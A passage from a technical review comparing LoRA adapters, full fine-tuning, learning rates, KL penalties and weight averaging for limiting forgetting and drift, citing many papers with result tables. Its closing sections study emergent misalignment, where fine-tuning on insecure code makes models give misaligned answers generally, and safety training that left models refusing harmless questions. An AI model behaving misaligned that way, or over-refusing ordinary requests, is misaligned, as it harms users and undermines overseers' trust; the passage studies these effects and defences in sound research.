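Full fine-tuning's advantage also depended on the optimizer. It had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when it used the same optimizer as pretraining, which was AdamW for Llama-2-7B. On GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with Muon (an optimizer that spreads each update across nearly all directions) gave a worse trade-off, as did fine-tuning Muon-pretrained models with AdamW. With plain SGD, models learned reasonably well but forgot much more at the same level of learning.

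The paper's explanation starts from an approximation. If $x$ is a layer's input on pretraining text and $\Delta W$ is the weight change, the rise in pretraining loss is roughly proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2.$$

Forgetting is small if the update hardly changes the layer's outputs on old text. In models pretrained with AdamW, the layer's inputs tend to be sparse, with a few large entries and many near zero. Each Adam step changes every weight by a similar small amount, so an output changes by at most that amount times the sum of the input's absolute values. This sum is low for sparse inputs. When AdamW trains an adapter, it changes the entries of $A$ and $B$ in the same even way, but their product can still change particular entries of the full matrix by a large amount.

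The sweeps are better evidence than the theory, which depends on strong assumptions about how updates line up with inputs. The supporting theorem covers only a single layer and uses a linear approximation of the new task's loss.

### Why smaller steps forget less

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) isolated the effect of the learning rate. They fully fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested general ability on six other tasks. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more general ability.

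They also compared the models' activations before and after training. At each layer, they found the main directions in which the activations varied and measured the average angle between the old and new directions. Higher rates produced larger angles at the same training loss. A lower rate can therefore preserve more of the original model's internal features while fitting the new data equally well.

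To see why, Rofin and colleagues followed the model along each of its early updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but each further increase in length reduced the loss by less. Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubled the change in the activations but less than doubled the progress on the new data.

This explanation also requires successive updates to point in different directions, because two short steps along the same line end where a single long step does. Training on small batches normally meets that condition, since each batch gives a different gradient. Rofin and colleagues found the same effect in a toy regression model, where large steps erased pretrained features that the new task did not need.

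Their results also make it harder to apply comparisons on older models to newer ones. They link greater forgetting after long pretraining to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate near the end, which leaves the model where the loss curves more sharply. A GPT-2 model trained on 8 billion tokens may therefore be less fragile than a current model trained on trillions.

The gain from a smaller learning rate can be large. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three models of three to four billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. These are averages for full fine-tuning, with general ability measured on instruction following, mathematics and programming:

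| Learning rate | MedCalc accuracy (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 53.4 | 69.2 |

Training at the lower learning rate reduced medical accuracy by 2.4 points but kept general ability 31 points higher. Researchers who chose the rate by medical accuracy alone would have picked the higher one and reported severe forgetting. An adapter would then look very protective by comparison.

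The best learning rate also depended on the data. On a product-classification task, a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$ when the training answers contained only labels, but it did worse when they included written reasoning. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning having more low-probability tokens, which cause larger updates.

Their theory gives an upper bound on how much general ability is lost for a fixed improvement on the new task. The bound falls as the steps get smaller, but not to zero. This agrees with their experiments, in which small learning rates greatly reduced forgetting but did not always eliminate it.

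Lin and colleagues also tested LoRA, but at the same two learning rates, which are far too low for most adapters. On their two Qwen models, LoRA at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ averaged 20.5% on MedCalc and 66.2% on general ability, while full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ averaged 52.2% and 70.2%. LoRA did worse on both, but this is weak evidence of how a properly tuned adapter would perform.

### Evidence in favour of adapters

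Some studies find less forgetting with adapters at equal accuracy. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks. The adapters and the fully fine-tuned models reached equivalent accuracy, but the adapters raised the loss on the pretraining text less. The equivalent accuracy rules out the simplest explanation for this difference, that the adapters had learned less.

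The learning rate could still explain why LoRA forgot less, because full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting. On one of the tasks, Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate for a rank-8 adapter. At high rates, the adapter forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model, with no corresponding change in its test accuracy. Which method forgot less therefore depended on the learning rate, even in a study that generally favoured LoRA.

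In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) provide some of the most careful evidence on adapters. They compared standard LoRA with five other adapter methods, using a separately tuned learning rate for each and three random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code, and measured forgetting by the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. They also trained an image model to draw a particular cat.

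LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of the 12 settings, including six of the eight that used language models. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on code, for example, its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA. The other methods' scores on the new task were often close to LoRA's, so the difference in forgetting would be easy to miss in a study that measured only that task.

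This is good evidence for choosing standard LoRA over other adapters. But Li, Lu and Liu did not include full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether adapters protect old abilities better than training all the weights. The learning rate also matters a lot. In one exception, on Qwen at the smallest adapter size, LoRA forgot the most of all six methods after tuning for accuracy selected a high learning rate for it.

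*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the largest advantage for adapters. Pandey trained BERT-base, a small model, on four classification tasks in turn and measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on each earlier task after training on later ones. Over five seeds, forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with a rank-8 adapter.

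The adapter forgot far less than full fine-tuning, but its final accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. Full fine-tuning must therefore have learned much more to begin with. Always giving the most common answer scores about 60% on average on the validation sets for these four tasks, so the adapter may have had little to forget.

This is probably because both methods used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is normal for fully fine-tuning BERT but low for an adapter.

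Pandey also tested whether low rank was responsible, by freezing different parts of the model. These results are averages over three seeds:

| What training could change | Weights frozen (%) | Forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 86.5 | 14.8 |
| Last layer | 93.0 | 13.2 |
| Last layer except its attention | 95.1 | 5.2 |
| Only the part outside the 12 layers | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| Rank-8 adapters on all layers | 99.7 | 2.6 |

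Freezing all 12 layers reduced forgetting almost as much as using adapters did. Pandey concludes that the frozen weights probably matter more than the low rank. This resembles Sun, Gupta and Iyyer's hypothesis that LoRA restrains a policy mainly by freezing most of its weights. But the table doesn't give accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the model kept what it had learned or was prevented from learning.

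Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained a small model, RoBERTa-base, on six tasks in sequence and found the opposite. They merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Adapters and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. After that, adapters of every rank lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst.

The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because their tasks and procedures differ. But the adapters in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment had clearly learned the first task, so that experiment is a better test of whether an adapter can keep what it has learned. An average can also hide a serious loss. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, the adapter lost about 36 points on one task, even though its average forgetting was only 5.6%.

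### How adapters forget

Adapters can cause substantial forgetting even in a single round of training. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), an ordinary LoRA model improved on its new task but lost a good deal of its original performance. Penalizing weight changes likely to harm old abilities recovered about four percentage points, so an explicit penalty was useful even with the low-rank limit in place.

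Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of this forgetting to a specific kind of weight change. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Like the pieces of an adapter's update, each piece of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition has one input direction $v_i$ and one output direction $u_i$. Its strength is the singular value $\sigma_i$. After full fine-tuning, the strongest pieces closely resembled those of the original matrix, but after LoRA training, some of the strongest pieces were new.

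They call these new directions *intruder dimensions*. To find them, they compute the cosine similarity between each of the ten strongest singular vectors of the trained matrix and every singular vector of the original matrix. A trained vector is an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold. The original vectors span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of many of them. For example, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.06 with the closest original vector.

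Low rank makes such directions more likely because it concentrates the update. A rank-one update puts its total size (Frobenius norm) into one direction. An update of the same size spread equally over 256 directions has only a sixteenth of that strength in each, so it is less likely to match the strongest original directions in strength. In Llama-2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at ranks up to 256 but not in the rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics.

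The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting in the RoBERTa learning-rate sweep and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. It had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the new task in either case.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each trained matrix:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{trained}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

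The factor $\lambda$ scales the intruder's strength, so $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognize duplicate questions, setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 reduced forgetting by about the same share without changing accuracy. Making intruders stronger increased forgetting.

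This is good evidence that those parts of the update harmed old abilities more than they helped with the new task. The control experiment is less convincing. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting, but this is unsurprising because those vectors carry the model's original abilities. A stricter control would shrink the whole LoRA update by the same amount, to check whether targeting the intruder dimensions is better than undoing some of the training.

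The scaling factor also affected forgetting. Adapters with $\alpha = 8$ reached the same accuracy as those with $\alpha = 2r$, but they had more intruders and forgot more, even at very high ranks. In these experiments, a small $\alpha$ was worse for retention by the time the adapter had learned the task, even though it shrinks the first updates.

Forgetting may also begin abruptly. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified model of attention with a low-rank change to its weights. Their results suggest that forgetting goes from little to substantial when the change exceeds a certain size, and that there is another threshold that depends on the number of layers. This is another reason to monitor the size of an update, whatever its rank.

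To look for the source of forgetting, Li, Lu and Liu sorted each matrix's singular directions by their original strength, then restored the original directions in the strongest, middle or weakest group. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting most for all six adapter methods.

The accuracy lost to this repair varied greatly. For the largest LoRA adapters trained on mathematics, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by only one point, but it lowered Llama's by 27 points while removing about half of the forgetting. In Llama, the changes that damaged old abilities were evidently mixed up with those that solved the new task. Developers therefore can't count on repairing an adapter after training with as little loss of accuracy as Shuttleworth and colleagues did.

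The two training methods may also lead models to rely on different features of the data. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task, while LoRA favours features that were common in the pretraining data, a preference the paper calls a *similarity bias*.

For example, suppose every harmful request in a training set concerns weapons and ends with the same unusual symbol. A model could learn to refuse based on the topic or the symbol. The symbol is the simpler rule, but the topic is more familiar from pretraining. If the finding applies here, a fully fine-tuned model would rely more on the symbol and a LoRA model more on the topic, so the LoRA model would behave better on requests without the symbol.

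Similarity bias could help explain why adapters sometimes preserve more of a model's old abilities than full fine-tuning does at equal accuracy, since reusing an existing feature may require less overwriting than building a new one. This bias would not protect against every flaw in the data. If labelers tend to prefer long or flattering answers, an adapter might learn to produce them more readily than full fine-tuning would, because length and flattery are also familiar from pretraining.

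## Comparing and combining adapters with other limits on drift

Developers have several other ways to limit drift, and they can combine most of them with an adapter. *Distillation*, like a KL penalty, limits changes in the policy's outputs. Here, it penalizes differences between the policy's predicted probabilities and the reference model's. L1 and L2 penalties limit the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the policy moved too far, and *weight averaging* mixes the trained weights with the starting weights after training.

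### Reducing the alignment tax on one model

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues compared these methods on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained the model to follow instructions, then aligned it with data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of their experiments used *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. In each of ten rounds, the policy generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

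As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell. To reduce these losses, they tried the following settings:

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty on weight changes | Five weights from 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty on weight changes | Five weights from 0.01 to 0.1 |
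| Distillation (squared difference in outputs) | Weights of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| Adapter on MLP layers | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Adapter on MLP and attention layers | Rank 16 |
| Weight averaging | Shares of the trained model from 0 to 1 |
| KL penalty, with PPO only | Coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

The methods reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. Weight averaging had a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including the KL penalty.

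Lin and colleagues tested adapters with rejection sampling and the KL penalty with PPO, so this comparison doesn't rank the two methods. It also puts adapters at a disadvantage, because adapters and full fine-tuning both used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with rejection sampling, and the best rate for an adapter is usually about ten times higher.

The low rate might explain why MLP-only adapters reached a reasonable reward only at rank 512, since Thinking Machines found that MLP layers alone were enough. Lin and colleagues also tested each method by fine-tuning the starting model on the best responses from an ordinary run. The adapters therefore learned from another policy's responses, without the protection that may come from training on a policy's own samples.

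The PPO runs provide more evidence about stability. In more than 20 runs, fully fine-tuned models with a KL coefficient below 0.05 collapsed before reaching their best reward. Some suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. Lin and colleagues mention in passing that adapters may reach a higher reward because they train without this collapse. This time the adapter's learning rate was ten times the full fine-tuning rate, so a rate that was too low doesn't explain its stability. These results are some evidence that adapters can tolerate a weaker KL penalty under a learned reward, but they don't show that adapters preserve more abilities.

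Squared-difference distillation and a KL penalty both compare outputs, but the KL penalty responds much more strongly when a rare response becomes more likely. Suppose the probability of one bad response rises from one in a million to 1%. The reverse KL is then about 0.08 nats, while the sum of squared differences is at most 0.0002. Squared-difference distillation is therefore a poor substitute for a KL penalty when the danger is a response that the reference model almost never gives.

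Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining text into the alignment data, as Ouyang and colleagues had done. Even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, mixing beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension. The added text was about 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, so it may have contained few examples of other skills.

### How much to average

Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2. Their formula makes this the trained model's share, so the averaged model would keep only a fifth of the alignment update. They report that this ratio does not reduce alignment performance, which is easier to explain if 0.2 is instead the starting model's share. Testing several ratios is safer than copying the number.

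The best ratio may also differ between layers. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and performance on the language tasks improved. They suggest that early layers hold features that all the tasks share, such as representations of words. Their method, heterogeneous model averaging, therefore uses separate ratios for the early, middle and late layers.

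On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, averaging raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, or about ten prompts out of 805. This is good evidence that averaging did not hurt the win rate, but weak evidence that it helped.

### Adapters under DPO

Because DPO already contains a KL constraint, a DPO run with an adapter tests the two limits together. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, compared this combination with several alternatives on about 61,000 preference pairs. In the table, "ability" is an average over 12 benchmarks, and "preference" is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge:

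| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B: ability | Preference | Qwen1.5-7B: ability | Preference | Llama-3-8B: ability | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 10.7 | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, β = 0.1 | 41.8 | 4.8 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 58.0 | 24.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, tuned β | 42.2 | 4.8 | 58.5 | 11.7 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Adapter | 41.7 | 4.6 | 58.6 | 11.3 | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| Weight averaging after training | 42.0 | 3.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 24.1 |
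| OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.8 | 59.5 | 11.9 | 59.3 | 24.9 |

The adapter and the tuned KL constraint performed too similarly to rank. Their ability scores differ by at most half a point. Their preference scores differ by less than one point, and the judge's inconsistency gives those scores a standard deviation of about 0.5. Both methods also had little alignment tax to prevent, since ordinary DPO matched or improved average ability on all three models.

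Weight averaging did much worse here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It erased the whole preference gain on both Qwen models and left ability below the starting level on Llama. Averaging may be most useful when training has done substantial damage.

OnDARE, proposed by Lu and colleagues, applies averaging during training. At each step, it applies a random part of the optimizer's update and adds a tiny multiple of the difference between the instruction-tuned and pretrained weights. It had the highest average ability on all three models, but it needs memory to store those differences. It works with an adapter only if the reference model was also trained with one.

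Lu and colleagues also weakened the KL constraint on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With full fine-tuning at $\beta = 0.001$, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from about 7 before DPO to 6.25. Training an adapter at the same $\beta$ would be a good test of whether an adapter can replace the constraint, but they reported no such run.

### Matching a safety comparison

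In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a larger apparent advantage for adapters. They trained models with DPO on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe and an unsafe response. They used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning and $10^{-5}$ for adapters. In Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 54% to 12%, while the adapter left it unchanged.

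The drop to 12% is severe, but it probably reflects excessive refusal more than lost knowledge. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it started with the right option, so a refusal was marked wrong. They also noticed that such models often refused harmless requests.

The adapter had also learned less about safety. A closer match comes from another experiment in the same paper, which added the jailbreak types in three rounds. These are the results for full fine-tuning after two of the three rounds, alongside the main comparison:

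| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe responses (%) | MMLU (%) | Mathematics (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe responses (%) | MMLU (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, all data at once | 16.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, two of three rounds | 22.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 10.7 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Adapter, all data at once | 29.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 54.4 | 46.2 |

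On Llama, the fully fine-tuned model after two rounds was about as safe as the adapter, and its MMLU score was only 1.5 points lower. On Qwen, it was safer but scored two points lower in mathematics, a difference of about one standard error for 500 problems. Most of the adapter's advantage therefore disappears when full fine-tuning stops earlier. The adapter did better in refusal training without DPO. On Qwen, it beat a model fully fine-tuned on a mixture of safety and general data in all three safety tests and all four tests of general ability, although the two runs used different data.

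Mou and colleagues attribute the adapter's performance to the direction of its updates. In refusal training, the adapter changed the weights in most layers more than full fine-tuning did, but it changed the model's activations on harmless requests less. Its updates were nearly orthogonal to the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix. This does not guarantee that the updates preserve other abilities, because a weight matrix uses many more than eight directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues also linked strong directions unlike any in the original matrix to more forgetting.

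In Mou and colleagues' tests, very low ranks somewhat increased the damage to general ability, while very high ranks weakened the safety gains. With $\alpha$ fixed at 16, the extra damage at low ranks fits the earlier first-step calculation, in which a lower rank moves the weights further for the same early progress.

### What an average score can miss

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) shows that an adapter and DPO's constraint can fail to prevent harmful drift even when used together. After DPO on helpfulness data with a rank-16 adapter, Mistral-7B's MMLU score hardly changed, at 59%, but its score from a toxicity classifier, where higher is better, fell from 1.3 to −9.4. The paper covers more than 300 adapter runs but no full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether adapters limited the damage.

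The same training raised the toxicity score of instruction-tuned Mistral from 1.3 to 2.2. The paper suggests that a model without instruction tuning is a poor starting point for DPO, and recommends supervised fine-tuning first. So choosing a better starting model may matter more than adding another limit on drift.

### The switched-off adapter as reference model

With full fine-tuning, a KL penalty usually requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory. For a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, that copy takes 16 gigabytes. An adapter makes the copy unnecessary, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* function is designed for this use, and its documentation gives DPO as an example.

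In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response with the adapter on, and the same model then computes the response's probability once with the adapter on and once with it off. The second computation adds a forward pass but no gradients. In DPO the responses are fixed, so a developer can compute the reference probabilities once before training starts. Even full fine-tuning then doesn't need a second copy of the model during training.

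There are two common cases in which switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference:

- **Training continues from an earlier adapter.** In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO continued training an adapter from supervised fine-tuning. Switching it off would have restored the model from before supervised fine-tuning, so the reference was a frozen copy of the earlier adapter. That copy is small, at 1.6 million parameters. Merging the earlier adapter into the weights and starting a new one also solves the problem.
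- **The initialization changes the frozen weights.** Hugging Face warns that OLoRA, a variant of LoRA, modifies the base weights before any training. The frozen weights alone are then no longer the original model.

Before the first update, with dropout disabled, the KL between the policy and its intended reference should be zero, and checking this catches both errors.

### Scaling an adapter is weight averaging

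Multiplying a trained adapter's update by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives

$$W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = (1-\lambda)\,W + \lambda\left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right).$$

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the starting and trained matrices, so a developer can reduce drift after training without storing another model. A function described in Hugging Face's *Helper methods* temporarily rescales an adapter this way. The factor must apply to the product $BA$, because halving both $B$ and $A$ would leave only a quarter of the update.

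In the earlier two-token example, a rank-one adapter shifted the logit gap by 5. Suppose the same adapter also shifts the gap by 2 towards a wrong answer on an unrelated prompt, which the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time.

| λ | Probability of rewarded token | Reverse KL on training prompt (nats) | Accuracy on unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
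| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Here, any gain in accuracy on the unrelated prompt comes with some loss of reward, but the tradeoff is much better after excessive training. If both shifts were twice as large, the rewarded token would have a probability of almost 1, and accuracy on the unrelated prompt would be only 14%. Halving that adapter would give the first row of the table, raising accuracy by 41 points and lowering reward by six points.

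Stopping halfway through training would have the same effect in this example, because the adapter moves in a straight line. Real training takes a winding path, so a scaled-down final model can differ from an earlier checkpoint.

Scaling is also closely related to the KL penalty. For an adapter on the output layer and a one-token answer, the scaled policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^{\lambda}$. If training reached the optimal policy for a KL coefficient $\beta$, this becomes

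$$\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta},$$

which is the optimal policy for a coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. Halving the adapter is then equivalent to doubling the penalty. Adapters in earlier layers pass through nonlinear functions, so for them this is only a rough guide, and the developer should measure reward and drift at each value of $\lambda$.

Other work treats the size of the update as a trade-off. In a theoretical analysis, *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) finds that a larger adapter scale improves performance on the new data but increases forgetting, and that an intermediate scale is best. *LiNeS* (2024) scales the update by a different amount in each layer. On an image model with adapters of ranks 16 to 128, this restored performance on other tasks at every rank and hardly affected performance on the new task.

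Weight decay on $A$ and $B$ also pulls an adapted model towards its starting point, but the effect is often tiny. With AdamW, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the decay shrinks each matrix by about 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

### Choosing a limit

The right limit on drift depends on which change would be harmful, so the developer should first identify that change and choose a test that can detect it.

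| Harmful change | First limit to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits errors in a learned reward | KL penalty, with a second measure of quality to decide when to stop | The coefficient sets how much extra reward can justify an unlikely response |
| The policy loses abilities that the training prompts don't cover | Lower learning rate, then a smaller λ | Both can reduce forgetting without examples of the lost ability |
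| Correct answers become less varied | KL penalty | Its optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions |
| Training collapses | Lower learning rate, a warm-up or a lower rank | The cause is often unstable optimization |
| The new behaviour appears in requests that don't need it | Switching the adapter off for those requests | This restores the original model exactly |

The last option requires a reliable way to sort requests. *SLIM* (2024) proposes sorting them automatically, since users can't be expected to decide for each one.

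After choosing a limit, a developer can try the cheapest measures first:

1. Set a minimum reward and a minimum score on the test for harm.
2. Tune the learning rate and save checkpoints throughout training. If the reward comes from a learned model, include a KL penalty from the start.
3. If no checkpoint meets both minimums, scale the update of the best few, for example with $\lambda$ at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. This costs only evaluation time.
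4. If that fails, add a limit aimed at the specific loss. For a lost ability, this could be training examples that use it, or a KL term on prompts of that kind.
5. Compare the result with full fine-tuning at the same reward before crediting the adapter.

Another option for step 4 is a penalty on weight changes, preferably one that accounts for which weights matter. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* bases its penalty on an estimate of how sensitive the original model is to each change. This requires extra memory and adds a coefficient to tune. Developers also rarely have the pretraining data needed for the estimate, so the paper argues that open-weight releases should include the estimate itself.

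A model can lose some abilities even when training combines several limits on drift. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used a rank-8 adapter on only eight of the model's 32 layers, set $\beta$ to 0.5, and added a loss term to keep the preferred responses likely, but it reports capability loss on some tasks. When a run combines several limits, removing them one at a time and comparing the results at equal reward shows which ones are useful.

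## Checking for unwanted changes in safety behaviour

A model can keep its mathematics and translation scores and still become less safe. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) notes that even a small adapter can weaken the refusal behaviour learned in alignment training. A low rank would protect safety behaviour only if harmful changes needed more directions than the adapter has.

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general, is a demanding test of this. In the first reported case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code.

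### Emergent misalignment at low rank

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment even when it changes each adapted weight matrix along only one direction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues consistently produced it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-1 adapters on only a few layers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues also produced it with full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, using data such as bad medical advice.

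These rank-1 adapters can still make large changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) follows earlier work in giving a rank-1 adapter $\alpha = 256$, and compares it with a rank-32 adapter at $\alpha = 64$ and half the learning rate. By the first-step formula, the rank-1 adapter's first update to a matrix is about 45 times as large as the rank-32 adapter's if the scaling is $\alpha/r$, and eight times as large if it is $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$.

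Drake and Eberstadt compared ranks directly by training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code and sampled 800 answers:

| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | About 10 |

The rank-1 adapter damaged safety behaviour the most. If limiting the rank protected that behaviour, the lowest rank should have done the least damage. The rank-1 adapter also learned little of the task.

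In this comparison, the main adapter runs used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, half the rate for full fine-tuning. Adapters usually need about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, so these may have been undertrained. But undertraining alone probably doesn't explain the result, because full fine-tuning produced less than 1% misaligned answers at every checkpoint, including one after only 11 steps. It also stayed near that level when a penalty on weight changes stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. A rank-1 adapter with a well-tuned learning rate might still behave differently.

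Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn a separate insecure-coding skill, so it strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has. In support of this, low-rank training moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away.

The pattern depends on the model and the data. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, about 2% or fewer of the answers were misaligned at every adapter rank. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-parameter model and 24% in the 7-billion one, so switching from an adapter to full fine-tuning is not a general defence either.

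### Adding a KL penalty to the adapter

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty helps when an adapter is already in place. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, then compared several defences. One mixed in 5% safe examples from other subjects. Another was SafeLoRA, which modifies the adapter after training. These are the percentages of misaligned answers to general questions:

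| Training data | Adapter alone | With KL penalty | With SafeLoRA | With 5% safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 15.6 | 1.4 |

The model's rate before fine-tuning was 0.08%, so the adapter alone did not preserve the model's original behaviour. The KL penalty cut the rate by 91.5% on average, the safe examples cut it by 87.1%, and SafeLoRA cut it by about 45%. A fourth defence, which penalized changes in internal activations, had almost no effect.

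SafeLoRA is the closest of these to a rank limit, because it works on the weights without looking at any prompts. It subtracts the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's to get a matrix $V$ for each layer, which stands for what alignment training changed. If an adapter's update $\Delta W$ points too far from $V$, SafeLoRA replaces it with

$$\frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}\,\Delta W.$$

The formula is not a strict projection. If $V$ has full rank, it rescales directions without removing any, and it can also shrink the whole update. Some of SafeLoRA's benefit may therefore come simply from undoing part of the training.

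Both SafeLoRA and the KL penalty interfered with learning. On questions from the training subject, models with either defence gave about half as many bad answers as undefended models. Because the models had been trained to give bad answers, the frequency of these answers shows how much of the task they learned. Mixing in safe examples barely changed this frequency but made answers less coherent in some runs.

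The KL penalty's drawback is clearer on harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues taught models arithmetic with altered symbols, such as a plus sign that means "multiply". Models reached 30–38% accuracy on the three altered versions with ordinary training, but only 0–1% with the KL penalty. SafeLoRA barely affected most of these scores. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the KL penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

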